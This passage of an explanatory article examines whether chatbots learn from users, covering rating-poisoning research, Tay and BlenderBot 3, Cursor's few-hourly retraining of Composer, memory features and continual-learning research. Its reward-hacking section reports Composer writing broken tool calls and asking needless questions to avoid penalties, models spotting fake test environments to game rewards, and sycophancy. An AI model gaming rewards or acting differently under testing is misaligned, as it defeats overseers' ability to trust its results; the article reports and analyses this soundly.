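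Nobody has shown that this works on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The experiments used simulated ratings and models with about 7 billion weights. The researchers trained the models directly on likes and dislikes, whereas OpenAI uses ratings as one reward signal among several. A company might also limit how many ratings it accepts from one account, remove suspicious ones, or notice the change in testing. Hillel and colleagues accept that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't examine, and they contacted major companies about the weakness.

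It is also uncertain whether the attack would work at ChatGPT's scale. If 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users each left one rating a week, OpenAI would receive 5 million ratings a week. A user who submitted 200 of them would account for one in 25,000, a much smaller share than the one in 100 at which the attack still worked well. The researchers found that the number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share, but this may not hold when the share is 250 times smaller.

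Dynomight's acquaintance had one long conversation, with no sign of a campaign of ratings, and the experiments give no reason to think that a single chat would noticeably change a later model's views. If thousands of people independently made the same case and the company trained on their conversations, the effect could be larger.

Someone who wants to influence future models might do better to publish an argument than to make it in a private chat. Only the company that runs the chatbot can train on a private chat, and only if the settings allow it. Any developer that collects text from the web can train on a public page, and OpenAI lists community sites among the main sources it collected for GPT-6 Astra. Dynomight's forum post about the tariff conversation may therefore have had a better chance of reaching later models than the conversation itself.

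## Cursor's coding model, retrained every few hours on user behaviour

GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came out weeks or months after their newest training data, so a chat with ChatGPT is unlikely to affect the answers other people get the next day. By contrast, in March 2026, researchers at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, described training a model on users' behaviour and releasing the new version about five hours later. Learning from the public was already an old idea with a bad reputation.

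### Tay and BlenderBot 3

Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Ingram (2016) described it as an experiment in real-time machine learning and reported that it posted Holocaust denial on its first day. Microsoft took it offline in under 16 hours, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *IA y confianza* (2025), a teaching case from the University of Texas. The company's head of research apologised that Friday, Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016).

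It is unclear how much Tay learned from its users, though people often cite it as a model that users taught to be racist. Its "repeat after me" option let users dictate posts, which required no learning. Other posts are harder to explain. One user suggested that Jews had probably carried out the 9/11 attacks, and Tay soon asserted it as fact. The cause could have been the user's message in the context, stored messages, or a change to the model itself. Microsoft's statement that some responses were inappropriate "as it learns" doesn't show which of these happened.

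Meta documented its own attempt much better. In August 2022, it released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights, to adults in the United States. Users could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any message and give a reason for disliking it. In its paper *BlenderBot 3*, Meta said it aimed to learn from helpful users while ignoring those who tried to trick the model.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 228,000 of the conversations. About 30% of users were adversarial or sent toxic messages. Even sincere ratings were unreliable. Paid raters judged that 53% of the replies users had marked as nonsensical were good. Dropping users whose ratings often disagreed with a classifier's predictions raised the classifier's accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training it on the paid raters' judgements gave an accuracy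 of 88.8%.

They then compared ways of training a smaller version of the model on the conversations. Training it to predict everything users had written lowered its quality score from 82.9% to 79.0%. Training it to produce more of the replies that the classifier rated well, and fewer that it rated badly, raised the score to 90.4%. The same classifier produced these scores, which favours the second method, so the test of the full-size model is better evidence. In that test, paid raters judged 94.4% of the updated model's replies good, compared with 85.3% of the original's. The raters saw only replies to conversations that Meta considered safe.

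Meta's method therefore worked, but it was slow and needed a lot of paid help. The training conversations ended in November 2022, and the paper appeared in June 2023.

### How Cursor's cycle works

Composer is Cursor's own model for programming. It reads and edits a user's files, runs commands and searches the web. (Cursor's owner, SpaceX's AI unit, renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November 2026, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Cursor wird Grok Build*.) The account of its rapid retraining comes from Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, where RL stands for reinforcement learning. The cycle has six steps:

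1. Cursor puts a checkpoint into service.
2. The editor records how people respond to it, over billions of tokens of interaction.
3. Software turns those responses into reward signals.
4. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
5. Cursor tests the new checkpoint for significant drops in performance.
6. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and starts again.

Users' ordinary behaviour serves as the feedback, so they don't have to rate anything. The post doesn't give a full list of signals, but an open-source imitation uses a simple one. In RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, a code suggestion counts as a success if the user presses Tab to accept it. It counts as a failure if the user makes a different edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user was only interrupted.

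Most training of coding models uses simulated projects rather than real use. Jackson and colleagues think simulations imitate a computer well but a person badly, and that real use avoids this problem. Models can also behave differently in a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake, and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

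Cursor first used the method on Tab, its autocomplete model, and reported a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. If the model had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users would have accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions.

### Why the data should come from the current version

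Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward of the model's responses:

J(θ) = Σ p_θ(y | c, x) · R(y)

Here R(y) is the reward for response y, and the sum covers all the responses the model might give. Users can react only to responses they have seen. If an older checkpoint wrote those responses, their frequencies differ from the current model's, so the developer has to weight each one by p_θ(y | c, x) / p_old(y | c, x).

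Suppose an old checkpoint made a small fix in 90% of cases and rewrote the whole file in 10%, while the current one does the reverse. To represent the current checkpoint using 1,000 old responses, each of the 100 rewrites must count nine times and each of the 900 small fixes about a ninth of a time. A standard formula for effective sample size gives 1,000² / (100 × 9² + 900 × 0.111²), or about 123. The old responses are therefore only about as informative as 123 new ones, and a few unusual reactions to rewrites could distort the result.

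Data are called on-policy when they come from the model being trained. Jackson and colleagues find the reward noisy even with on-policy data, so each update needs a large batch. With older data, they see a greater risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. For example, if users complain that Composer explains too little, training on their reactions will make its explanations longer. If Cursor kept training on the same reactions for a week, the explanations would keep growing, but the data would contain no complaints about length because no user had seen the longer versions. Releasing a new checkpoint every few hours lets users object to a change before training takes it further.

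### What improved

Cursor tested the method by giving some users the updated Composer 1.5 and comparing the results. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These seem to be relative changes, so if users had kept 80% of the edits before, they would now keep about 81.8%.

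The improvements are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the starting levels or the margins of error. Still, a user keeping an edit is better evidence of its quality than a thumbs-up, because flattery can earn a good rating, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, but can't make a program run. Users do keep bad code, though, when they don't notice what is wrong with it.

### Reward hacking

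A model can also learn to raise its reward in ways the developer didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. It might split its code into pointlessly small functions because short functions score better on a measure of complexity. Cursor found two cases of reward hacking in Composer.

The first involved tool calls, the instructions Composer writes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer then began to write broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. One explanation is that most normal attempts at hard tasks fail, and each failure makes similar attempts less likely. Nothing made broken calls less likely, so their share grew. This is simpler than the explanation Jackson and colleagues give, that Composer "figured out" the trick and used it deliberately.

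Suppose Composer writes a broken call on 5% of hard tasks. If training cuts the ratio of normal attempts to broken calls by a factor of ten, broken calls rise to 34%. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the training data and counting them as failures.

In the second case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Suppose an edit scores +1 if the user keeps it and −1 otherwise, while a question scores 0. An edit with probability p of being kept scores 2p − 1 on average, so asking scores higher whenever p is below 50%.

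Some of those questions would be useful, because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But in Cursor's actual reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not noticed through monitoring and changed the function to stabilise the rate. Cursor did not publish the new formula. In the invented example, subtracting 0.4 from the reward for each question would make asking the better choice only when p is below 30%.

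This kind of avoidance can make the published measures look better. Suppose users make 80 easy requests and 20 hard ones, and keep 95% of the easy edits and 50% of the hard ones, or 86 edits out of 100. If Composer responds to half the hard requests with a question instead of an edit, users keep 81 edits out of 90. The share of edits kept rises from 86% to 90%, although users get less working code. It therefore makes sense for Cursor to track how often Composer edits as well as how many edits survive.

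Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is riskier in real use but also harder to get away with, because users want to get something done. That is true when the cheating inconveniences them, but insecure code often causes them no trouble, at least at first. Hillel and colleagues found that a malicious user's ratings could teach a small model to write more insecure code. Cursor's post doesn't mention any filter for malicious users.

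### What Composer learns from a user

Suppose a programmer spends an hour persuading Composer that a software library is unsafe, and Composer replaces it. The programmer keeps the new code, which counts as a success. As with a thumbs-up in ChatGPT, training on that success makes Composer slightly more likely to replace a library when another user objects to it, but doesn't necessarily teach Composer that the first library is unsafe.

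One session would also have a tiny effect. If it contained 200,000 tokens and the whole batch contained 2 billion, it would make up one part in 10,000. But if thousands of programmers independently removed the same library, Composer might stop suggesting it, even to people who had never complained. The model learns tendencies shared by many users, most of whom never meant to teach it anything.

Of all the cases, this is the closest to what Gemini promised dynomight's acquaintance. A company can change a model for everyone within hours of a conversation, but Cursor does this using pooled behaviour, and nothing suggests that it singles out a particularly persuasive session. Cursor's practice is also not evidence that Google does anything similar.

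In its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor promises not to train on customers' data if they switch on a setting called Privacy Mode. If they switch it off, Cursor may train on their code, prompts and actions in the editor. Cursor turns Privacy Mode on by default for teams, and administrators can stop members from turning it off. The training data therefore probably over-represent people who work alone, who may be less strict than a large company about documentation or code review.

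Cursor has also considered tailoring Composer to particular organisations, which would make each person's behaviour count for much more. If a team of 20 used the tool equally, each programmer would supply 5% of the data, and the model might pick up that person's bad habits along with the good ones.

### Whether Cursor continued the method

Cursor published results of real-time training only for Composer 1.5, and its accounts of later models focus on other methods. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated sessions that imitate the editor as closely as possible. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, doesn't mention real-time training. Cursor may still use it, since a launch announcement mostly covers work done before the launch, and updates based on users' behaviour come afterwards.

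Composer 2.5 did use another technique that turns a correction in the context into a change in the weights. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the training software inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the wrong tool less likely. The software then adjusts the weights so that the model's probabilities without the hint move towards its probabilities with it:

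p_θ(y | c, x) → p_θ(y | c + hint, x)

If the model chose the wrong tool 20% of the time without the hint and 1% of the time with it, training would push the error rate without the hint down towards 1%. A user's correction could in principle serve as the hint, and the model would then carry a lesson from one conversation into others. Cursor says it constructs the hints itself and doesn't mention taking them from users.

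Later models have learned from users on a larger scale. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* announced a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including real interactions between programmers and AI agents, but it doesn't mention updates every few hours. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), about a later model in the series, emphasises longer reinforcement learning on harder tasks. Cursor has shown that rapid retraining is possible, but it is unclear whether any model it offers today is still retrained that often.

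### Testing a model that changes several times a day

A five-hour cycle allows up to 33 new checkpoints a week. Before release, Cursor tests each one on several sets of tasks, including CursorBench, which it built from its own engineers' work. CursorBench tasks are more realistic than those in many public tests. The typical instruction is only 390 characters long, and the solution changes a median of 181 lines of code. Cursor also measures code quality and how the model behaves towards the user.

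Small losses are difficult to detect this way. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench. If the benchmark had 500 tasks, two equally good checkpoints could easily differ by three percentage points by chance. A checkpoint that was really 0.2 points worse than the previous one would almost certainly pass. If that happened 33 times in a row, the model would lose 6.6 points in a week without failing a test. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version, as well as with the previous one, would catch this. Regular tests of skills that recent users rarely needed would also catch it, since further training can cause a model to lose those skills (known as catastrophic forgetting).

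More frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If a test wrongly rejected 5% of good checkpoints, Cursor would lose one or two a week to that test alone. Making the test more lenient would reduce false alarms but let more bad checkpoints through.

Some faults take longer to appear than a retraining cycle. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If someone discovers a security flaw in that edit a month later, training will already have treated the edit as a success, and Cursor may have released more than 140 checkpoints since. Finding such flaws in advance requires tests designed to detect them, and even those can mislead if the model detects a test environment and behaves differently, as Cassano describes.

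Frequent updates also make Composer hard for outside researchers to evaluate. If an evaluation took two weeks, the report could be 67 checkpoints out of date when it was finished. Anthropic's fixed model IDs avoid this problem. A company that updates its model every few hours could save some checkpoints for outside study, but the results would apply to the current version only if little had changed. Researchers would also need to examine the process that produces the checkpoints, including what it rewards, which failures block a release and how quickly the company can restore an earlier version.

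The cycle may slow down anyway. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work alone for hours before a user looks at the result, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging finished work. If a task took eight hours and Cursor released a new checkpoint every five, it would have replaced the checkpoint before the user reacted. Cursor would then have to train on reactions to an older version or wait longer between releases, and waiting would leave more time for testing.

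## Memory features and research on learning after release

Cursor retrained one model for all its users. A memory feature instead changes the answers that one person gets, without changing the model. It also gives people an obvious reason to believe that a chatbot has learned from them, since the chatbot can bring up last week's conversation without a reminder.

### What ChatGPT and Claude save

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, was a list of saved memories. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which introduced the June 2026 version, the model usually added to the list only after a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". These notes went out of date, so ChatGPT might recommend restaurants in Singapore long after the user had flown home. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which writes notes from past chats without the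 user having to ask. The 2026 version keeps a summary up to date, and can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. It looks for relevant material when that is likely to improve the answer, rather than searching everything for every reply, and adds what it finds to the context. A list of sources may appear below the reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may omit some of what shaped the answer.

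Claude's memory stores similar information, which Anthropic lists as the user's job and projects, the people and places in their life, and their preferences about communication and code. Memory is on by default for personal accounts, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Claude adds notes over time, but users can update its memory at once by telling it to remember something, according to a guide from Syracuse University. Paying users can also have Claude search their old chats. Google's Gemini can use past chats too.

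Deleting a conversation from ChatGPT doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. To remove the information, a user has to delete the memory, the original chat and any other copy, such as a file. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT bring the subject up less often but doesn't delete the stored information.

### One note about tariffs

Suppose a user spends an hour on Monday arguing that tariffs mostly raise prices for domestic buyers, and the app saves a one-line note about it. On Thursday the user asks in a new chat whether the government should tax imported steel. If the app selects the note as relevant, it adds the note to the context. Other users' chats don't include the note, so only this user's answers change, and they change back if the user deletes the note and the old chat.

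The effect depends on how the app words the note. It might save either of these:

- "The user thinks that tariffs mostly raise domestic prices."
- "Tariffs mostly raise domestic prices."

The first tells the model something about the user, which it could reasonably use to skip the basics or to present the strongest opposing case. The second no longer shows who made the claim, so it looks like an established fact. An experimental prompt in *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) shows how that could happen. It has a model turn a conversation into short declarative notes and label each one as a fact, preference, intention, rule or other item. The prompt also forbids inventing facts, so a model that follows it carefully should keep "the user thinks", but one that follows it loosely could drop those words. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*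 (2026) found that memory systems that heavily extract, merge or rewrite notes often make it unclear where a claim came from.

Neither note contains the user's arguments. Ben could go back and check his evidence because he kept it in a diary, but he couldn't have done so if he had written down only his conclusion. If the user's main argument on Monday rested on a mistake, the model can't discover this on Thursday unless the app also retrieves the old chat.

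Claude might not save the note. By default, Anthropic leaves sensitive subjects, including health, religion and politics, out of Claude's memory, and an opinion about tariffs could count as politics. If a user chooses to include these subjects, Claude shows a notice whenever it saves something about one of them.

The note could still reach other people indirectly, because OpenAI may train on both chats and remembered information if a user with a personal account leaves the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on.

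A temporary chat in ChatGPT can use existing memories, though it doesn't create new ones. To test how the model answers without memory, the user has to select "Unpersonalized" before the chat begins.

### What memory does to the answers

OpenAI illustrates the benefit of memory with an underwater photographer who asks what they need to buy for automatic flash exposure. Without memory, ChatGPT gave a general checklist and left the user to work out which parts were compatible. With memory, it named the user's camera, housing and flashes, and recommended a particular trigger.

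ChatGPT's memory scores rose between 2025 and 2026 in OpenAI's own tests, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The score for factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and the score for staying accurate as time passed rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. The score for following users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, so ChatGPT still failed more than a quarter of those tests.

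These scores are higher when a model uses what it has stored. They don't measure whether memory makes it agree with the user more, and a chatbot that tailored its view of tariffs to the note might even appear to follow preferences well. In its 2025 account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI has since rebuilt the memory system.

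Huang and Zhang's method for studying pushback would work here too. A researcher could ask the same question about tariffs many times with a note saying that the user favours them, many times with a note saying that the user opposes them, and many times with no note. Neither note contains evidence about tariffs, so if the two notes shifted the model's verdict in opposite directions by similar amounts, the model would be responding to who was asking.

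### Whether a saved note counts as learning

This could be called learning because what happens in one conversation changes later answers, for months if nobody deletes the note. Stored text can improve performance as well as personalise answers. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested a coding agent that saves useful instructions from the repairs it makes, with no change to its weights. Over 27 paired runs, the agent scored 0.055 higher on average than a version that never updated its memory.

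That gain depended on keeping separate instructions for different kinds of task. The same agent beat a version with a single shared memory by 0.063, so the shared memory seems to have been slightly worse than no updates. An instruction that helps fix one type of bug can make another type harder to fix.

The case against calling this learning is that a note gives the model no new ability. It can record that a user prefers to write in Welsh, but if the model's Welsh is poor, the note won't improve it. The model also has to find the note and apply it each time, whereas a person who has learned something often does it automatically. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) tested 17 models on this kind of automatic change in behaviour, and none scored above 66% overall. They scored 75.0% on acquiring preferences but only 17.6% on inhibition, which means stopping something that experience has shown to be a bad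 idea.

The objection that deleting the note undoes the change is weaker, since a head injury can erase what a person knows without showing that they never learned it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) offers a better test. It treats answering from a stored history as remembering, and reserves the stronger claim of continual learning for cases where feedback improves later behaviour. The coding agent meets that standard in a modest way. A note that the user is vegetarian is useful but only a reminder, and the tariff note changes Thursday's answer without making it better.

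### Why companies don't train on each chat as it arrives

A developer could instead change the weights after every conversation. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during further training. *Rethinking Memory in Continual Learning* (Zhang, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a balance between plasticity, the ability to acquire new knowledge, and stability, the ability to keep old knowledge.

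A toy model with two weights shows how forgetting happens. It multiplies two inputs by its weights and adds the results:

log-odds of "yes" = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Question A has the inputs (1, 1), and its correct answer is "yes". Question B has the inputs (1, 0), and its correct answer is "no". If both weights start at 1, the model gives "yes" a probability of 88% for A and 73% for B, so it is right about A and wrong about B.

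Training on B alone can change only w₁, because B multiplies w₂ by zero. Lowering w₁ to −2 fixes B, giving "no" a probability of 88%. But it also lowers the log-odds of "yes" for A from 2 to −1, and its probability from 88% to 27%. Weights of −2 and 4 would answer both questions correctly. Training on B alone can't reach them, but training on A and B together can find such a solution.

Real models behave similarly. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) trained a model on a set of skills by three methods. Right after this training, the model produced exactly the right procedure for 77% to 84% of requests, depending on the method. That performance quickly disappeared when the model was trained on new skills. *Lifelong Compositional Feature Replays Beat Image Replays in Stream* reports that image models that learn well from shuffled data also forget when the same kind of data arrives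 in chronological order, as chats do.

Mixing new material with plenty of old material reduces forgetting but takes more computation. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes full retraining on an expanded dataset as effective but too expensive for frequent updates. A company that trained on each chat immediately would also have no time to test the result or filter out mistakes, flattery and deliberate attempts to corrupt the model.

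### How the sleep framework works

Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni published on 27 October 2026, presents a possible solution. It is based on *Language Models Need Sleep*, which had an early version in September 2025. The paper compares today's models, which can't move anything from their context into their weights, to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones.

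Behrouz and colleagues' design, called Hope, adds blocks of weights that change at different speeds while the model is in use. In one version, the fastest block updates every 1,000 tokens, another every 5,000 and the slowest every 10,000. Hope is therefore an exception to the rule that ordinary use leaves a model's weights unchanged. The fast block picks up new information quickly but soon overwrites it. Before that happens, the model stops taking in new text and "sleeps":

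1. The software calculates the fast block's next update without applying it.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block.
3. It treats the model as it stood before the update as a teacher. The student is the same model with the update and the new weights in place.
4. It trains the new weights to make the student's output match the teacher's, and freezes all the others. The training text comes from the model itself.
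5. It applies the update, clears the fast block's temporary weights and puts the new weights into use.

Leaving aside how the fast block stores the text, the aim is to make the model answer without the context as it did with it:

p_new(y | x, ∅) → p_old(y | x, c)

In the earlier example, the model had an 80% chance of saying "yes" after an hour of argument. With perfect consolidation, it would have the same chance in a fresh chat. The student copies the teacher's answers whether or not the reasons behind them are good, so a concession made under pressure would transfer as well as a justified one.

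Matching the teacher's probabilities gave the student the knowledge, but Behrouz and colleagues found that it still used this knowledge poorly. They therefore hid the endings of passages that the teacher had written and rewarded the student for completing them in a similar way:

reward = γ · r_meaning + (1 − γ) · r_wording

Here r_meaning is 1 if the two endings mean the same and 0 if they don't, r_wording measures how few edits would turn one into the other, and γ sets the balance. If two 20-token endings mean the same but differ by five edits, r_wording is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75, and the reward is 0.875 when γ is 0.5. (If there are too many edits, r_wording is zero.)

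Freezing the old weights protects existing knowledge. In the toy model, this would mean leaving w₁ unchanged and adding a third weight for question B. The new weights take up little room because each set consists of two narrow grids of numbers instead of one large square one. A square grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million numbers, while two grids of 4,096 by 64 have about 0.5 million in total, or 3% as many.

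This protection is limited. Part of the model selects which weights process each input, and it could send an old question to the new weights and get a different answer. The new weights also run out eventually, since in practice the developer builds in spare ones at the start and switches them on as needed. Clearing a fast block makes room in it, but the slowest block has no slower one to take its contents.

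In a second stage, which the paper also calls dreaming, the model writes several pieces of training text about the material it has taken in. The software keeps the most promising pieces and a few chosen at random, trains a separate copy of the model on each, and checks whether the copy does better on the task. A piece gets a reward of 1 if the copy improves and 0 if it doesn't, and these rewards train the model to write more useful material. OpenAI's "dreaming" is a different process that rewrites notes outside the model.

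### What the sleep experiments found

The test most similar to remembering a conversation used factual passages from SQuAD, a standard set of reading questions. The model studied either one passage or 200, then answered questions without seeing the text again.

| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
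| SEAL, an earlier self-training method | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Sleep added 17 percentage points after one passage, but only about 4 without dreaming. Most of the benefit therefore came from the practice texts, an idea that Behrouz and colleagues adapted from SEAL. Sleep outperformed SEAL by 2 to 3 points, but the model still got more than half the questions wrong.

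On visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, the method succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 72.5% for SEAL. The test had eight puzzles with five attempts each, so the difference was only three successes (32 versus 29 out of 40). The researchers had also filtered out puzzles that the small model couldn't solve under standard settings.

The consolidation stage raised Qwen3-8B's score from 73.8% to 79.2% on one mathematics competition set, but only from 68.1% to 69.0% on another. The extra weights contributed about one point of the first gain, since the score would have been 78.2% without them. These tests measure reasoning, so they provide little evidence about whether the model retained its old knowledge.

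A translation test measured forgetting more directly. The models learned Manchu and Kalamang, two languages new to them, one after the other. A model that relied only on its context lost most of what it had gained, but Hope with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. The sequence was short, though, compared with the thousands of conversations a chatbot might have in a day.

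For the same number of training steps, sleep takes about four times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning. Behrouz and colleagues argue that sleep takes less computing to reach a given result, because fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same mathematics scores. They ran their experiments on small open models, and none of the tests involved users who argued, flattered or lied.

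### Whether today's systems improve with experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models that kept their experience as text while their weights stayed fixed. The tasks came from six fields, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. Each task was a series of related problems with a hidden pattern, such as an opponent's habits, that a system could discover as it worked.

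A strong model may do well from the start without learning anything, so the researchers ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement it had achieved:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, a gain of 25%. The best system's gain was about the same.

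| Model | How it kept its experience | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which retrieves relevant notes | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook | 8.6% | $62.80 |
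| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history in context | 6.2% | $15.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% | $13.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. In their table, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did better with the full history than with the notepad, but Gemini did slightly better with the notepad, and Mem0 did as well as the full history. Developers have since released stronger models, so the exact figures will be out of date.

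Notes can also lower a model's score. In the poker task, Sonnet 4.6 scored about 317 when it started each hand afresh and 115 when it kept a notepad, a drop of nearly two-thirds. The researchers attribute such losses across the benchmark to false generalisations and outdated beliefs.

In one task, systems had to answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. The database had obscure labels, and its layout changed halfway through. Asawa and colleagues often saw systems stick to a mistaken early idea about the database even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

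An agent forecasting sales made the opposite mistake. It first predicted that sales of a bed frame in New York would stay at about 228 a year. After its overall score slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, it predicted instead that sales would grow by 16% a year, from 321 to 580. The score covered 75 separate forecasts and gave no information about this bed frame in particular. These systems could be both too rigid and too easily moved, like Gemma, which held on to answers it could see but overreacted to criticism.

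*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) examined when experience helps with later tasks. It compared sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks designed so that early solutions could be reused later with sequences that offered no such guarantee. On the controlled sequences, memory designs differed clearly in how well they picked up new skills. On the ordinary sequences, the gains were often small, and memory sometimes made performance worse. A user's chats probably resemble the ordinary sequences, since a conversation about tariffs is of little help with a later one about a recipe.

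### Weights for one user

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents any updates to a model's weights for individual users of ChatGPT or Claude. They describe memory as notes, summaries and searches of past chats. OpenAI writes that dreaming lets ChatGPT "learn from many conversations", but the result is text that the user can review and correct. Behrouz and Mirrokni, writing for Google in October 2026, still described language models as "largely static" once deployed. Cursor's rapid retraining pools data from many users, so it does not update weights for individual users either.

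Storage alone would rule out a complete copy of the model for each user. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so copies for 500 million users would need 70 billion gigabytes. Small add-on weights like those in the sleep framework would be more practical. At 100 megabytes per user, they would need 50 million gigabytes. A large company could store that much, but it would still have to train, test and load a different set of weights for every user.

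Personal weights would also be harder to inspect and correct than notes. Someone who regrets Monday's argument can find the line about tariffs in the notes and delete it. If the argument had changed their personal weights, there would be no line to delete. The company could restore a copy from before Monday, but the user would lose everything the model had learned about them since.
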